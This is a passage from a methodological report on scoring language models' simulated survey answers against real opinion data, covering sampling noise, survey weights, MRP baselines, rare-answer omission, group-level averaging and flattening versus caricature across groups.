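The match in answer shares is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, and sampling noise barely lowers real people's score on it. MiniMax M3 scores far lower on this component but makes up the difference on the indirect effect, which small human samples estimate poorly. To judge distributional alignment, a researcher should compare the match in answer shares with the best attainable score for that component and ignore the total. In a separate test, a simple classifier distinguished each model's simulated respondents from real ones almost without error.

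### How many respondents it takes to tell two models apart

Take model B from the comparison of distances, which answers the worry item (0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10), and a new model D, which answers (0.28, 0.42, 0.20, 0.10). Their true TVs are 0.10 and 0.12, so B is better by 0.02. Model B puts "a lot" too high and "some" too low, and model D does the reverse. As long as the sample shares for these two answers lie between the two models' figures, the measured difference is

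TV(D) − TV(B) = p̂(a lot) − p̂(some) − 0.08.

With n respondents, the measured difference between the two models has a standard deviation of √(0.69/n), which is 0.083 for 100 respondents and 0.026 for 1,000. Even a survey of 1,000 people will often rank the two models wrongly on this question. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the true difference must be 2.8 times this standard deviation, which would take about 13,500 respondents.

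The effect of sampling noise on the measured difference between two models depends heavily on the direction of their errors. If model D answered (0.52, 0.18, 0.20, 0.10) instead, its TV would also be 0.12, but both models would err in the same direction. The sampling errors would then nearly always cancel, and the measured difference would be 0.02 even with a few hundred respondents.

A benchmark averages over many questions, which reduces the noise but introduces another source of uncertainty, because one model's lead varies from question to question. Suppose the average lead is again 0.02, the true lead has a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions, and the sampling noise on each question is as large as for B and D. With k questions and different respondents for each, the standard error is

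√[(0.05² + 0.69/n) / k].

| Questions | Respondents needed per question |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 1,230 |
| 100 | about 265 |
| 200 | about 90 |

With 49 questions or fewer, no number of respondents is enough, because the choice of questions alone leaves too much uncertainty. If the same people answer every question, more respondents are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in simulations based on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation accounted for how each rater behaves across items.

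Using thousands of questions doesn't make up for having only a handful of respondents per question, because noise makes good and bad models look alike. With 30 respondents per question, the average measured lead of B over D shrinks from 0.02 to 0.016. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between a perfect model and a slightly worse one. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than spreading them over more items. They scored average ratings instead of distributions, so their numbers are only a rough guide here.

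These requirements are hard to meet for small groups. With 30 respondents, about the number of Black Republicans in one Pew survey, the comparison between B and D would require more than 500 questions, and none of the 15 surveys has more than 128.

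## Survey weights and the errors they leave

The noise floor measures how much a random sample differs from the population by chance. Real samples also differ systematically, because some kinds of people are more likely than others to end up in them. Pollsters correct part of this bias by weighting the answers, which changes the shares a model has to match and makes those shares noisier.

### Why respondents do not mirror the population

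Some of the imbalance comes from the survey design. Pew Research Center recruited extra Hispanic, Black and Asian adults in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to improve its data on those groups. It also picks one adult from each household it samples, so an adult who lives alone is four times as likely to be picked as one who shares a home with three others.

Nonresponse adds to the imbalance. The recruitment surveys for Pew's American Trends Panel had a response rate of 11 percent. Of the people Pew then invited to join, 73 percent agreed, and 34 percent of those were still active at the time of the July 2025 survey. Of the panelists sampled for that survey, 94 percent answered. The product of these four rates is about 3 percent. According to Pew Research Center's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?*, the panel has too many college-educated people and too few young adults.

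In the worry item, people over 50 are half the population. Suppose that 100 people respond and only 25 of them belong to the younger half. If both age groups answer in their usual proportions, the shares are:

| | A lot | Some | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Younger half | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sample, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
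| Sample, weighted | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A younger person's weight is 0.50/0.25 = 2, and an older person's is 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. The 45 older people who gave the answer "a lot" have a combined weight of 30, and the five younger people who did have a combined weight of 10, so the answer gets 40 out of a total weight of 100.

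Without weights, a model that gives the population's exact shares would have a TV of 0.10. Model B from the comparison of distances, which answers (0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10), would have a TV of 0.075 and so rank above the perfect model.

### Design weights, post-stratification and raking

A design weight corrects for unequal chances of selection. It is one divided by a respondent's probability of selection, so someone with half the usual chance counts double. Pew Research Center notes that pollsters know these probabilities for a random sample but can only estimate them for volunteers.

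Post-stratification corrects the sample after the interviews, as in the example above. The researcher sorts respondents into cells, such as age groups, and scales each cell to its share of the population. This becomes impossible when the cells combine many traits. The seven attributes that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, from age to religion, have 21,600 possible combinations, about twice the number of people in their largest survey.

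Raking needs only the population total for each trait. The researcher first adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population's shares of men and women, then adjusts them again to match its shares at each education level. The second step may disturb the first, so the researcher repeats both until all the totals match. Pew and many other pollsters use raking as their standard method.

Pew Research Center starts from design weights, adjusts them to population benchmarks, and adjusts them again among the people who completed the survey. It then trims the highest and lowest 1 percent of weights. Trimming reduces noise in the estimates but can make the weighted sample match the benchmarks slightly less closely.

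### A national weight can be wrong for a subgroup

Pew's weighting matches race in combination with education, gender, age and party, but it matches religion, volunteering and internet use only for the country as a whole. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the Black respondents have the right mix of religions, even if the full sample does.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that half of each age group lives in cities, and that a survey has weights based on separate totals for age and place of residence:

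| | Share of population | Share of weighted sample | Answer "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, city | 25% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Younger, countryside | 25% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Over 50, city | 25% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Over 50, countryside | 25% | 35% | 0.70 |

The weighted totals for age and place are both right, since each age group and each place makes up half of the weighted sample. The national estimate for "a lot" is also right, at 0.40. But the estimate is 0.16 instead of 0.20 for the younger half, and 0.64 instead of 0.60 for people over 50. A researcher who scores a model on age groups should check the makeup of each group and, if population figures exist, weight within it.

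### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size expresses this loss:

effective n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In the worry example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 133.3, so the effective size is 100² / 133.3 = 75. This raises the noise floor from 0.066 to 0.076. Weighting on more traits usually makes the weights vary more. If that cut the effective size to 67, the noise floor would be 0.080.

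Kish's formula is an approximation because it uses only the weights. Age predicts who answers "a lot", so weighting by age makes that share more precise than the formula implies. In this example, the weighted share for "a lot" is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 100, but the share for "not at all" is only as precise as one from a sample of 63. Over all four answers, the differences nearly cancel, and the floor is still 0.076.

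The loss is larger in practice. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that the actual sample size in their Pew data is on average 1.8 to 2.0 times the effective sample size. At that ratio, 100 respondents have an effective sample size of 50 to 56, and the floor is about 0.09. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that split-half distances were within 2 percent of the formula's prediction. If they used raw counts in the formula, the weighted halves should have been 34 to 41 percent further apart than predicted. Either they used effective sample sizes, or Kish's approximation overstates the loss in these data.

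Readers can often work out the effective sample size from a published margin of error. For a share near 50 percent and the usual 95 percent confidence level, the effective size is about (0.98 / margin)², with the margin written as a proportion. Pew Research Center gives a margin of 1.3 percentage points for the 9,916 respondents in its July 2025 survey, which implies an effective size of about 5,700. The effective size is about 520 for the 967 Black respondents and about 310 for the 564 Asian respondents.

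A subgroup's effective size has to be calculated from its own weights. All 25 younger people in the example have the same weight, 2, so their effective size is 25. Applying the national ratio of 75 percent would give about 19.

### Which benchmarks use weights

Santurkar and colleagues apply survey weights when they compute the share of people who chose each answer, while Durmus and colleagues count each respondent equally. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues apply post-stratification weights where they can, for example to the European Social Survey. A few datasets, including GlobalOpinionQA, were available only in aggregated form, and they use the shares from these as given, so the benchmark mixes weighted and unweighted targets. Shankar and colleagues use Pew's weights in all their analyses of opinion in Asia.

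Only 8 of SimBench's 20 datasets come from representative sampling. Others contain the answers of paid crowd workers or of people who chose to take a personality test online. One of them, a collection of joke ratings, has no known participant demographics, so researchers cannot weight it. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the actual participants in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it is a crowd worker from the United States. This makes the sample the reference population. The approach is consistent, but a good score on such data is not evidence that the model can predict the general public's answers.

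Rennard and Xypolopoulos use weighted shares for their main results and raw counts for some secondary ones, including their analysis of rare profiles. They found an average TV between weighted and unweighted shares of 0.029 for the whole population, 0.040 for groups defined by one attribute and 0.053 for groups defined by two. The choice barely affected their main conclusions. For example, one attribute explained a model's errors better than two combined in 78.4 percent of cases with weights and 78.3 percent without.

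The same figures limit how far weighting can change the ranking of models, which that check does not cover. If the target moves by an average TV of 0.053, each model's average TV can change by at most 0.053, and the gap between two models by at most 0.106. GPT-4o's average error was at most 0.188 and Mistral-7B's at least 0.329, so weighting cannot reverse their order. It could reverse the order of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are closer together. The two best models in Meister and colleagues' benchmark were 0.003 apart, far less than the 0.029 by which weighting moves even the national shares in the Pew data.

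A survey can also have more than one reasonable set of weights. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* reports that support for the Affordable Care Act in volunteer samples was 51 percent after weighting on demographics and 46 percent after adding political traits such as party and ideology. On a yes-or-no question, that difference moves the target by a TV of 0.05. Wu and Bodhwani recommend repeating an analysis under other plausible weights, which takes little extra work because it requires no new answers from the model.

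### Errors that weights leave

**Nonresponse.** Weights correct only for the traits they include. Within each cell, the people who answered stand in for those who did not. Suppose that in both age groups, people who worry a lot are a quarter more likely than others to respond. Weighting by age leaves them overrepresented within each group, so the estimate for "a lot" is 0.445 instead of the true 0.40.

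Weighting can leave large errors in samples of volunteers. In 2016, Pew Research Center collected more than 30,000 interviews from three online volunteer panels and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points without weights, and no weighting method reduced it below 6 points. Adding political traits to the demographic weights reduced the error by a further 1.4 points, while complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. These figures apply more directly to crowd-worker datasets, which also rely on volunteers, than to Pew's randomly recruited panel.

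Coverage error arises because some people have no chance of selection. The postal address file that Pew samples from covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population, and Pew interviews only in English and Spanish.

Weighting by age cannot correct for a loaded question or the order of the answer options, because these shift the answers of young and old alike. People may also answer an interviewer differently from a web form. Wu and Bodhwani warn that differences in interview mode or translation between countries can look like differences in opinion. A model could then lose points for failing to reproduce a difference that the survey method created.

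**Translation.** People and models often answer different versions of a question. Pew conducted its Asian surveys in local languages, but the public files contain only English wording, so Shankar and colleagues hired translators to put the questions back into languages such as Hindi, Thai and Sinhala. The translators agreed well with one another, but their wording may still differ from what respondents heard. Hu and colleagues use official English versions throughout so that their scores do not also measure a model's skill in other languages, but this means the model never sees the wording that many respondents answered.

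**Drift.** Opinions change between the fieldwork and a model's training. The Pew surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used date from 2017 to 2021, while their models' training data ends between 2024 and 2026, and their prompts do not give a date. They accept that some of the measured error may be real change in opinion. If the share who worry "a lot" has since risen from 40 to 46 percent, a model that matches current opinion exactly has a TV of at least 0.06 against the older survey. Memorized survey results would instead make a model look better. SimBench's prompts give the year for the European Social Survey and Afrobarometer, but its default prompt for OpinionQA identifies the model only as being from the United States.

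### Why the noise floor does not include them

The share of a sample that gives answer a has three parts:

sample share = population share + bias + sampling error.

The floor measures the typical size of sampling error, which differs from one sample to the next. It leaves out bias, which is the same in every sample drawn and questioned in the same way. Bias cancels between split halves, and the formula for the floor has no term for it.

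Adding respondents reduces only the sampling error. In the study of volunteer samples, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 percentage points, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

Survey bias shifts the distribution that a model is scored against. With 10,000 respondents, the floor on the worry item is 0.007. If worried people respond more readily, as in the nonresponse example, a model that gives the population's true shares has a TV of about 0.045, while a model that reproduces the survey's error scores about 0.007 and looks almost perfect. Small differences between good models may therefore reflect which one better matches the survey's errors. To find these errors, researchers need outside evidence, such as official statistics or a second survey using another method.

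### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Weights cannot rescue a group with very few respondents. The standard way to estimate opinion in such groups is multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which borrows information from similar people elsewhere in the survey. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts people's answers from traits such as age, race, education and region.
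2. Use it to estimate the answer shares for every combination of traits, including combinations with few or no respondents.
3. Average these estimates, weighting each combination by the number of such people in the population or subgroup.

"Multilevel" means that the regression pulls the estimate for a small group toward what the group's traits predict. Suppose that 60 percent of a group's 30 respondents answer "a lot", while the regression predicts 45 percent. If groups typically differ from such predictions by five percentage points, the group's own answers get a weight of about 0.24, and the estimate is 49 percent. With 1,000 respondents, the weight would be 0.91 and the estimate 59 percent.

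Pew Research Center points out that MRP needs a separate statistical model for each question, which suits an election forecast better than a poll on many topics. MRP also needs population counts for combinations of traits, but US government surveys do not record party, ideology or religion. It will make a group with unusual opinions look more ordinary than it is. And because MRP uses the same answers as any other method, it cannot fix a badly worded question.

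MRP is still the right baseline for a language model used to estimate the opinions of small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos argue that researchers should compare simulated respondents with MRP rather than using no baseline. They did not run MRP, but they tested a much simpler calculation based on the same idea. To estimate the answers of Black Republicans, for example, they added the survey shares for Black adults to those for Republicans and subtracted those for the whole population. For groups defined by two attributes, this gave an average TV of 0.062, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini.

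The first figure is too favorable because the same respondents contributed to the prediction and to the answers it was scored against. When separate halves of the sample were used for the two, the average TV was 0.106, still less than half the model's error. GPT-5.5, whose errors were about a third lower on the two surveys where it was tested, would probably still have been less accurate than simple addition.

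The addition and MRP both use survey answers to the question, while the language model had none. A fair test would hide some respondents' answers, fit MRP to the rest, and score MRP and the language model against the hidden answers. Repeating the test with MRP fitted to fewer and fewer respondents would show how many interviews the language model can replace. Researchers could also add the language model's estimate to the regression as another predictor. If the predictions for hidden respondents did not improve, the language model would have added no information beyond the survey.

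## How scores weight minority answers and minority groups

The phrase "minority views" can mean answers that few people choose, or the opinions of members of a small group. People who answer "not at all" to the worry item may come from every part of society, while members of a small religious group may answer much as everyone else does. A score can handle rare answers well and small groups badly, or the reverse, so researchers have to check the two separately.

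### What a missing answer costs

Suppose the worry item had a fifth option, "the danger does not exist", and people's shares were (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02). A model answers (0.42, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08, 0). Its TV is 0.02, which would be an excellent result on any benchmark described so far. Yet in a country of 50 million adults, the model never gives the answer that a million people would choose. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.010 bits. KL from human to model is infinite, as it was for model A in the comparison of distances.

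Neither TV nor KL measures the omission well. TV would also be 0.02 if the model moved two percentage points from "a lot" to "some", even though no answer would then be missing. KL would still be infinite if the missing answer had 40 percent support. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) derives the same contrast for simulated samples drawn from a finite pool of candidate respondents. If the pool lacks some pattern of answers, KL may be infinite, while TV stays bounded.

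Smoothing, the usual way to avoid the infinite value, replaces zeros with small numbers. A common method adds a constant to each of the model's shares and rescales them to add up to one. The choice of constant can decide which of two models ranks first. The table compares the model above with a second model that keeps the rare answer at 2 percent but gets the common ones wrong. The second model's shares are (0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02), for a TV of 0.15.

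| Constant added to each share | KL, rare answer missing | KL, common answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.271 | 0.052 |

The model without the rare answer scores better than the other model with either of the larger constants and worse with the smallest, although neither model's answers change. Published constants differ enough that they would reverse the order of these two models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that models state with the ones they act on, uses 0.001. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses 0.00000001. Neither paper measures public opinion.

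Smoothing is better justified when the model's shares come from counting sampled answers. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) notes that rare answers may not appear in a finite sample and describes Laplace smoothing as a natural remedy. Classic Laplace smoothing adds one to every count, so with 30 sampled answers and five options, an option that never appeared gets 1/35, or 2.9 percent. This is reasonable because 30 draws from a perfect model would miss a 2 percent answer more than half the time. But when the model directly states a share of 0 percent, there is no sampling error to correct, and the added constant only reflects how heavily the researcher wants to penalize the omission. A study that reports KL should therefore give the constant and show whether a different one changes the ranking.

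### Checking for missing and neglected answers

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting an overall distance together with checks on missing support and on low-frequency answers. Missing support is easy to compute:

missing share = sum of p(a) over all answers a with q(a) = 0.

When each person gives one answer, the missing share (the share of people whose answer the model never gives) cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV), because TV is the largest difference between the model's and the population's probabilities for any set of answers. Comparing the two shows how much of the error is omission. Models A and B both have a TV of 0.10, but the missing share is 0.10 for Model A, which never answers "not at all", and zero for Model B.

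A model can avoid a missing share by giving every option a tiny probability, so researchers also need to measure the recall of low-frequency answers. One version takes all the answers that between 1 and 10 percent of people choose, and reports the fraction to which the model gives at least half the human share. Recall alone rewards flat predictions, because a uniform guess on the five-option item gives 20 percent to every answer and has perfect recall. Researchers therefore need to report recall together with a distance.

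Current models leave out common answers as well as rare ones. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had models simulate up to 500 respondents each, answering survey questions that allowed several choices. In the three surveys whose population matched the simulated one, 66 of the 128 pairs of model and option had no simulated respondent who chose that option. Two of five models produced nobody who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1 percent of real respondents had. In Germany, two of three models produced nobody who named immigration as an important issue, although 23 percent of real respondents did. One simulated German sample left out options that accounted for more than half of the choices real respondents made.

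Chance can't explain the larger omissions. The 500 simulated respondents had only 57 to 120 distinct profiles, and repeated calls with the same profile gave nearly the same answer. But even with only 57 independent respondents, the chance that nobody would give an answer with a 22.1 percent share is less than one in a million. For getting married, which 3.7 percent of real respondents had done in the past year, the chance of a zero is about 12 percent, so a zero from a single model is weak evidence of a real omission.

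When Doudkin asked for the probability of each option instead, no option was missing. A model can achieve this almost automatically, since it only has to give every option a probability above zero. Doudkin notes that a simulated person who gives four options probabilities of 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent may still pick the same one every time. The check for missing support is therefore informative for sampled answers, but stated percentages need the stricter recall check.

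Another simple check counts how many different options a model uses. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Training brought the models' answers closer to people's on average, but the number of options they used per question fell from 2.1–2.7 to 1.1–1.7, compared with 3.6 for people. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much", although 53.8 percent of people said they trusted them somewhat. The count is useful for detecting this loss of variety, but it ignores which options a model uses and how often, so a model that answered at random would pass.

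Noise in the human data affects all these checks. In a survey of 100 people, an answer with a 2 percent share was chosen by only two people, one of whom may have ticked the wrong box. Researchers should either set the minimum share for a rare answer high enough that more than a few respondents chose it, or pool results across many questions.

Written summaries also underrepresent rare opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, then scored how well model-written summaries represented each opinion. Every model represented the self-described minority less well. These participants held unusual opinions on a policy question such as tariffs, but did not necessarily belong to a demographic minority.

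### Group errors that cancel in the total

A model can match the overall distribution of answers in a population exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. The first answer is chosen by 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, but the model predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second. The actual and predicted answers both split 50–50 overall, so the total variation distance between them is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group.

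The two age groups in the worry item are a milder example. A model that gives the national shares for both people over 50 and the younger half has a TV of 0 in aggregate but 0.20 for each group.

If every person belongs to exactly one group, and group g makes up a share w(g) of the population, then

aggregate TV ≤ Σ w(g) × TV(g).

The two sides are equal unless one group's error on an answer cancels some of another's. The formula also limits the effect of a small group. A TV of 0.6 for a group of 5 percent adds at most 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the total. Even if the model were completely wrong about that group, with a TV of 1, it could still match the population exactly if its answers for the other 95 percent were off by 0.053 in the opposite direction.

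This limit applies only if the model's aggregate answer is the weighted sum of its group answers. If a researcher asks about the whole country in a separate prompt, the answer may not equal that sum. A good national score then sets no upper or lower limit on the group errors.

### Population-weighted, equal-group and worst-group averages

To keep errors from canceling, researchers compute a distance for each group before averaging. They then have to decide how much each group counts. In this invented example, three groups make up 70, 25 and 5 percent of the population, and the entries are TVs:

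| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 70% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Group of 25% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Group of 5% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Population-weighted average | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| Equal-group average | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Worst group | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Model H is better by the population-weighted average because it is accurate for the largest group. Model J is better when every group counts equally because of its lead in the middle group. H is better again when each model is judged by the group it matches worst. The three rules therefore do not form a single scale from favoring majorities to favoring minorities.

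The worst-group result is also the least certain. Suppose the human data come from 1,000 people, divided among the groups in proportion, with answers spread as they are on the worry item. Even a perfect model would then have an average TV of about 0.025 for the largest group, 0.042 for the middle one and 0.093 for the 50 people in the smallest. Its population-weighted average would be 0.03, and its worst-group figure at least 0.09. Taking the maximum over many groups increases this error because it tends to select the small group whose sample happened to be least representative. H's lead over J in the smallest group is 0.02, which is far too small to trust on one question. As Rennard and Xypolopoulos found with rare profiles in the Pew data, a model's apparent failure on small groups can be mostly noise in the human shares.

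Occhipinti and colleagues gave each annotator group equal weight within a task so that groups with more ratings would not dominate. When given no demographic profile, instruction-tuned models were closer to White annotators than to Black annotators by 0.047 on their similarity score, and base models by 0.089. When the researchers matched the number of raters per text across groups, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for most models. Sample size therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent disadvantage of Black annotators.

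### Recent results by group

Other studies have found that averages hide poor results for particular groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) trained a survey simulator on a small pilot sample and compared how people's traits related to their answers in the real and simulated data. The agreement coefficient was 0.85 overall, 0.69 for the oldest age group and 0.40 for conservatives. Because the groups were small, the paper calls these gaps suggestive.

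*MixDPO* (2026) measured how strongly a small Llama model preferred the replies that annotators had chosen, and broke the results down by the annotators' education. Education groups with few annotators tended to score below the average over all comparisons. They also tended to score below the average that counted each education group equally, even though equal weighting made these small groups count for more.

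Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They trained simple regressions on survey questions with known results to correct models' answer shares, then tested the corrections on questions not used in training. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 100, based on Wasserstein distance. The correction raised this score by an average of 16.3 percent across all models, surveys and ways of obtaining the shares.

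The gains varied by region. On a survey about science and health, the average score of five models rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America, but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe. The regressions were fitted to all groups together, so they applied the same correction to every group. This raised scores for regions whose answers were far from the models' defaults and lowered scores for some whose answers were already close.

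Much of the average gain came from one weak model, OLMo-2-7B, whose score for Central Africa rose from 38.0 to 79.0. For Qwen-2.5-72B, a stronger model, the correction lowered the average over the 18 regions from 86.2 to 84.9 but raised the score of the worst region from 75.6 to 79.2. Whether it improved Qwen therefore depends on whether the model is judged by its average score or by its worst region. Kambhatla and colleagues caution that they had only four to six test cases per group and that few of the changes in individual groups' scores were statistically significant. The models also date from 2024.

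### Which weighting is right

Wu and Bodhwani do not consider any of the three averages correct for every study, and they ask researchers to choose one based on the claim their study makes. A forecast of a national poll should weight groups by population, and a claim to represent every group needs a result for every group. The choice is harder, and partly a moral one, when a score is meant to measure how well a model represents people in general.

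Under **proportional representation**, each person counts equally, so groups count in proportion to their size. The main argument for this rule is that any other gives one person's answer more influence than another's because of the group a researcher placed them in. However, the rule does not ensure that a model is equally accurate for everyone. A model could misstate the opinions of a 5 percent group on every question and lose at most a few hundredths in the score, so a developer trying to improve the score would have little reason to fix the problem. The harm from the error may also be out of proportion to the group's size. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must validate simulated samples for subgroups because these are often the most affected by the decisions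 that follow.

Most comparisons of countries count every country equally, which keeps small countries visible in the score. If countries were weighted by population, China and India would make up about a third of a global score, and Uruguay less than a thousandth. Someone in Uruguay who wants to know whether a model matches Uruguayan opinion can't learn that from its accuracy on China. The same reasoning supports equal weight for religious or ethnic groups.

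However, the result depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Suppose the researcher splits the largest group in the table above into two halves, each 35 percent of the population, and each model's TV is the same in both halves as in the whole group. With four groups, the equal-group average is 0.15 for model H and 0.155 for model J, so H overtakes J even though no person or model has changed an answer.

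Scores also depend on which attribute is used to divide people into groups. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared scores for demographic groups with scores for the general population on the same questions. Scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by how religious people are, 5.0 points for groups defined by political views, and only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. An equal-group average over age and gender would therefore make the same models look better than one over religion and politics. These attributes also overlap, so an average over several of them counts each person more than once.

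Defenders of equal weighting can reply that countries and religions are not arbitrary divisions, because people recognize them and organize around them. That is a good reason to prefer some groupings, but it still leaves more than one possible list. Kutzner and colleagues require researchers to specify subgroups before validation, which at least prevents them from choosing the division that favors their model. Repeating the analysis with another reasonable division shows whether the ranking depends on the choice.

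The worst-group score is the only one of the three that a developer cannot raise by improving results for groups that are already well served. This matters because a model's accuracy about other groups does not help people whose own group it misrepresents. If a city used simulated residents to plan services, a large error about one neighborhood could do more damage than small errors about every neighborhood.

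Used alone, though, this rule would favor a change that made a model slightly better for one group and much worse for all the others. It also relies on the noisiest number in the table. A more defensible version sets a maximum distance for every group, allows for sampling error in each, and compares the models that meet this limit by one of the averages.

Protecting rare answers can conflict with protecting small groups. If 2 percent of a population says that members of some minority should have fewer rights, a recall check would reward a model for giving that answer. For cases like this, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* proposes restricting the answers to a window of reasonable ones. But whoever defines the window can exclude opinions that are merely unpopular, and the opinions with the least support are the most likely to be excluded. Filtering the target distribution also hides prejudice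 from researchers who want to measure it.

Filtering out answers suits a chatbot that speaks to the public better than a model that estimates survey results. If developers leave some answers out, they can publish a list of them and their combined support, so that readers can tell a deliberate exclusion from a model's failure to represent a view.

The choice of weights matters less when one model matches every group at least as well as another does, and some groups better. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines this kind of Pareto improvement for models with several objectives, and the definition applies here if the match with each group is treated as an objective. Apart from noise, no weighting by group can then rank the better model lower. Neither the correction of Qwen's answers nor a switch from model H to model J is a Pareto improvement. In such cases, a table with each group's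 distance, number of respondents and margin of error is more useful than any single average, because readers can apply their own weights.

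## Differences between groups and links between questions

A table with each group's distance still does not show whether a model makes the groups too alike or too different. Two invented models answer the worry item for its two age groups as follows:

| | People over 50 | Younger half | TV from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.15) | – |
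| Model K | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Model L | (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0) | (0, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 |

Model K, described earlier, gives both groups the national shares, so it shows no difference between them. Model L also matches the whole population exactly, but it doubles every difference between the groups.

### Flattening and caricature

A model's groups can differ from each other less than the real groups do, or more. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error flattening and the second caricature.

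Other researchers use "flattening" and "caricature" differently. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses "flattening" to mean a loss of variety within one group, as when simulated women all give much the same answer. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) counts a free-text response as a caricature if a classifier can tell it from text written without a persona and if it is more about the persona than the topic. For instance, when GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mostly about identity. The test compares the model's texts only with one another, so it needs no human answers but cannot show how much real groups differ.

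A model's answers can vary too little within groups and also differ too much between them. Chen and colleagues measure the combined effect as the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. If the worry item's options are numbered 1 to 4, age explains 16 percent of the variation in people's answers. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in US survey data, but 60 to 69 percent in the language models' answers. Percentages generated by the same models closely matched overall US opinion, with JS divergences of 0.011 to 0.023.

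The explained share can be high even when the gap between groups is correct. Suppose a model answers (0.40, 0.60, 0, 0) for people over 50 and (0, 0.60, 0.40, 0) for the younger half. Both average answers are exactly right, but age now explains 40 percent of the variation because the model leaves out most of the disagreement within each group. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the gaps directly, using the share of each group at the high end of the scale. The models widened these gaps by a factor of two to four. A team using the models to find the group with the strongest attitude would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

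Models do not always exaggerate differences between groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the job role in a simulated employee's profile, the answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other staff. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested on everyday norms made societies look more similar than they are.

### Cultural Divergence Preservation

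Chae and colleagues' metric, Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP), measures flattening and caricature between countries. For each question, the researcher averages the countries' answer shares, counting every country equally, and computes the JS divergence of each country from that average. Cultural divergence (CD) is the mean of these values over all countries and questions, and

CDP = 100 × CD(model) / CD(people).

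A CDP below 100 indicates flattening and one above 100 indicates caricature. For the two age groups, CD is 0.036 bits for people, 0 for model K and 0.224 for model L, so the CDP is 0 for model K and about 630 for model L. Model L only doubles the differences between the groups, but JS grows roughly with the square of those differences, and faster still when an answer's share in one group falls to zero.

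In a controlled test, Chae and colleagues altered real survey answers by known amounts. They used six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. Moving every country a fifth of the way toward the average lowered CDP to 62 on the World Values Survey questions and 64 on the personality test. Making each country's differences from the average 50% larger raised CDP to 254 and 231, respectively.

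These changes barely affected the usual distance. Even when every country received the same average answers, the JS divergence from the real World Values Survey answers was only 0.022, about 9 percent of the median for the language models in the study. A model that captured no national differences could therefore score better on JS than all of them. The differences between countries were much smaller than the models' errors, so an average distance mostly reflected errors unrelated to those differences.

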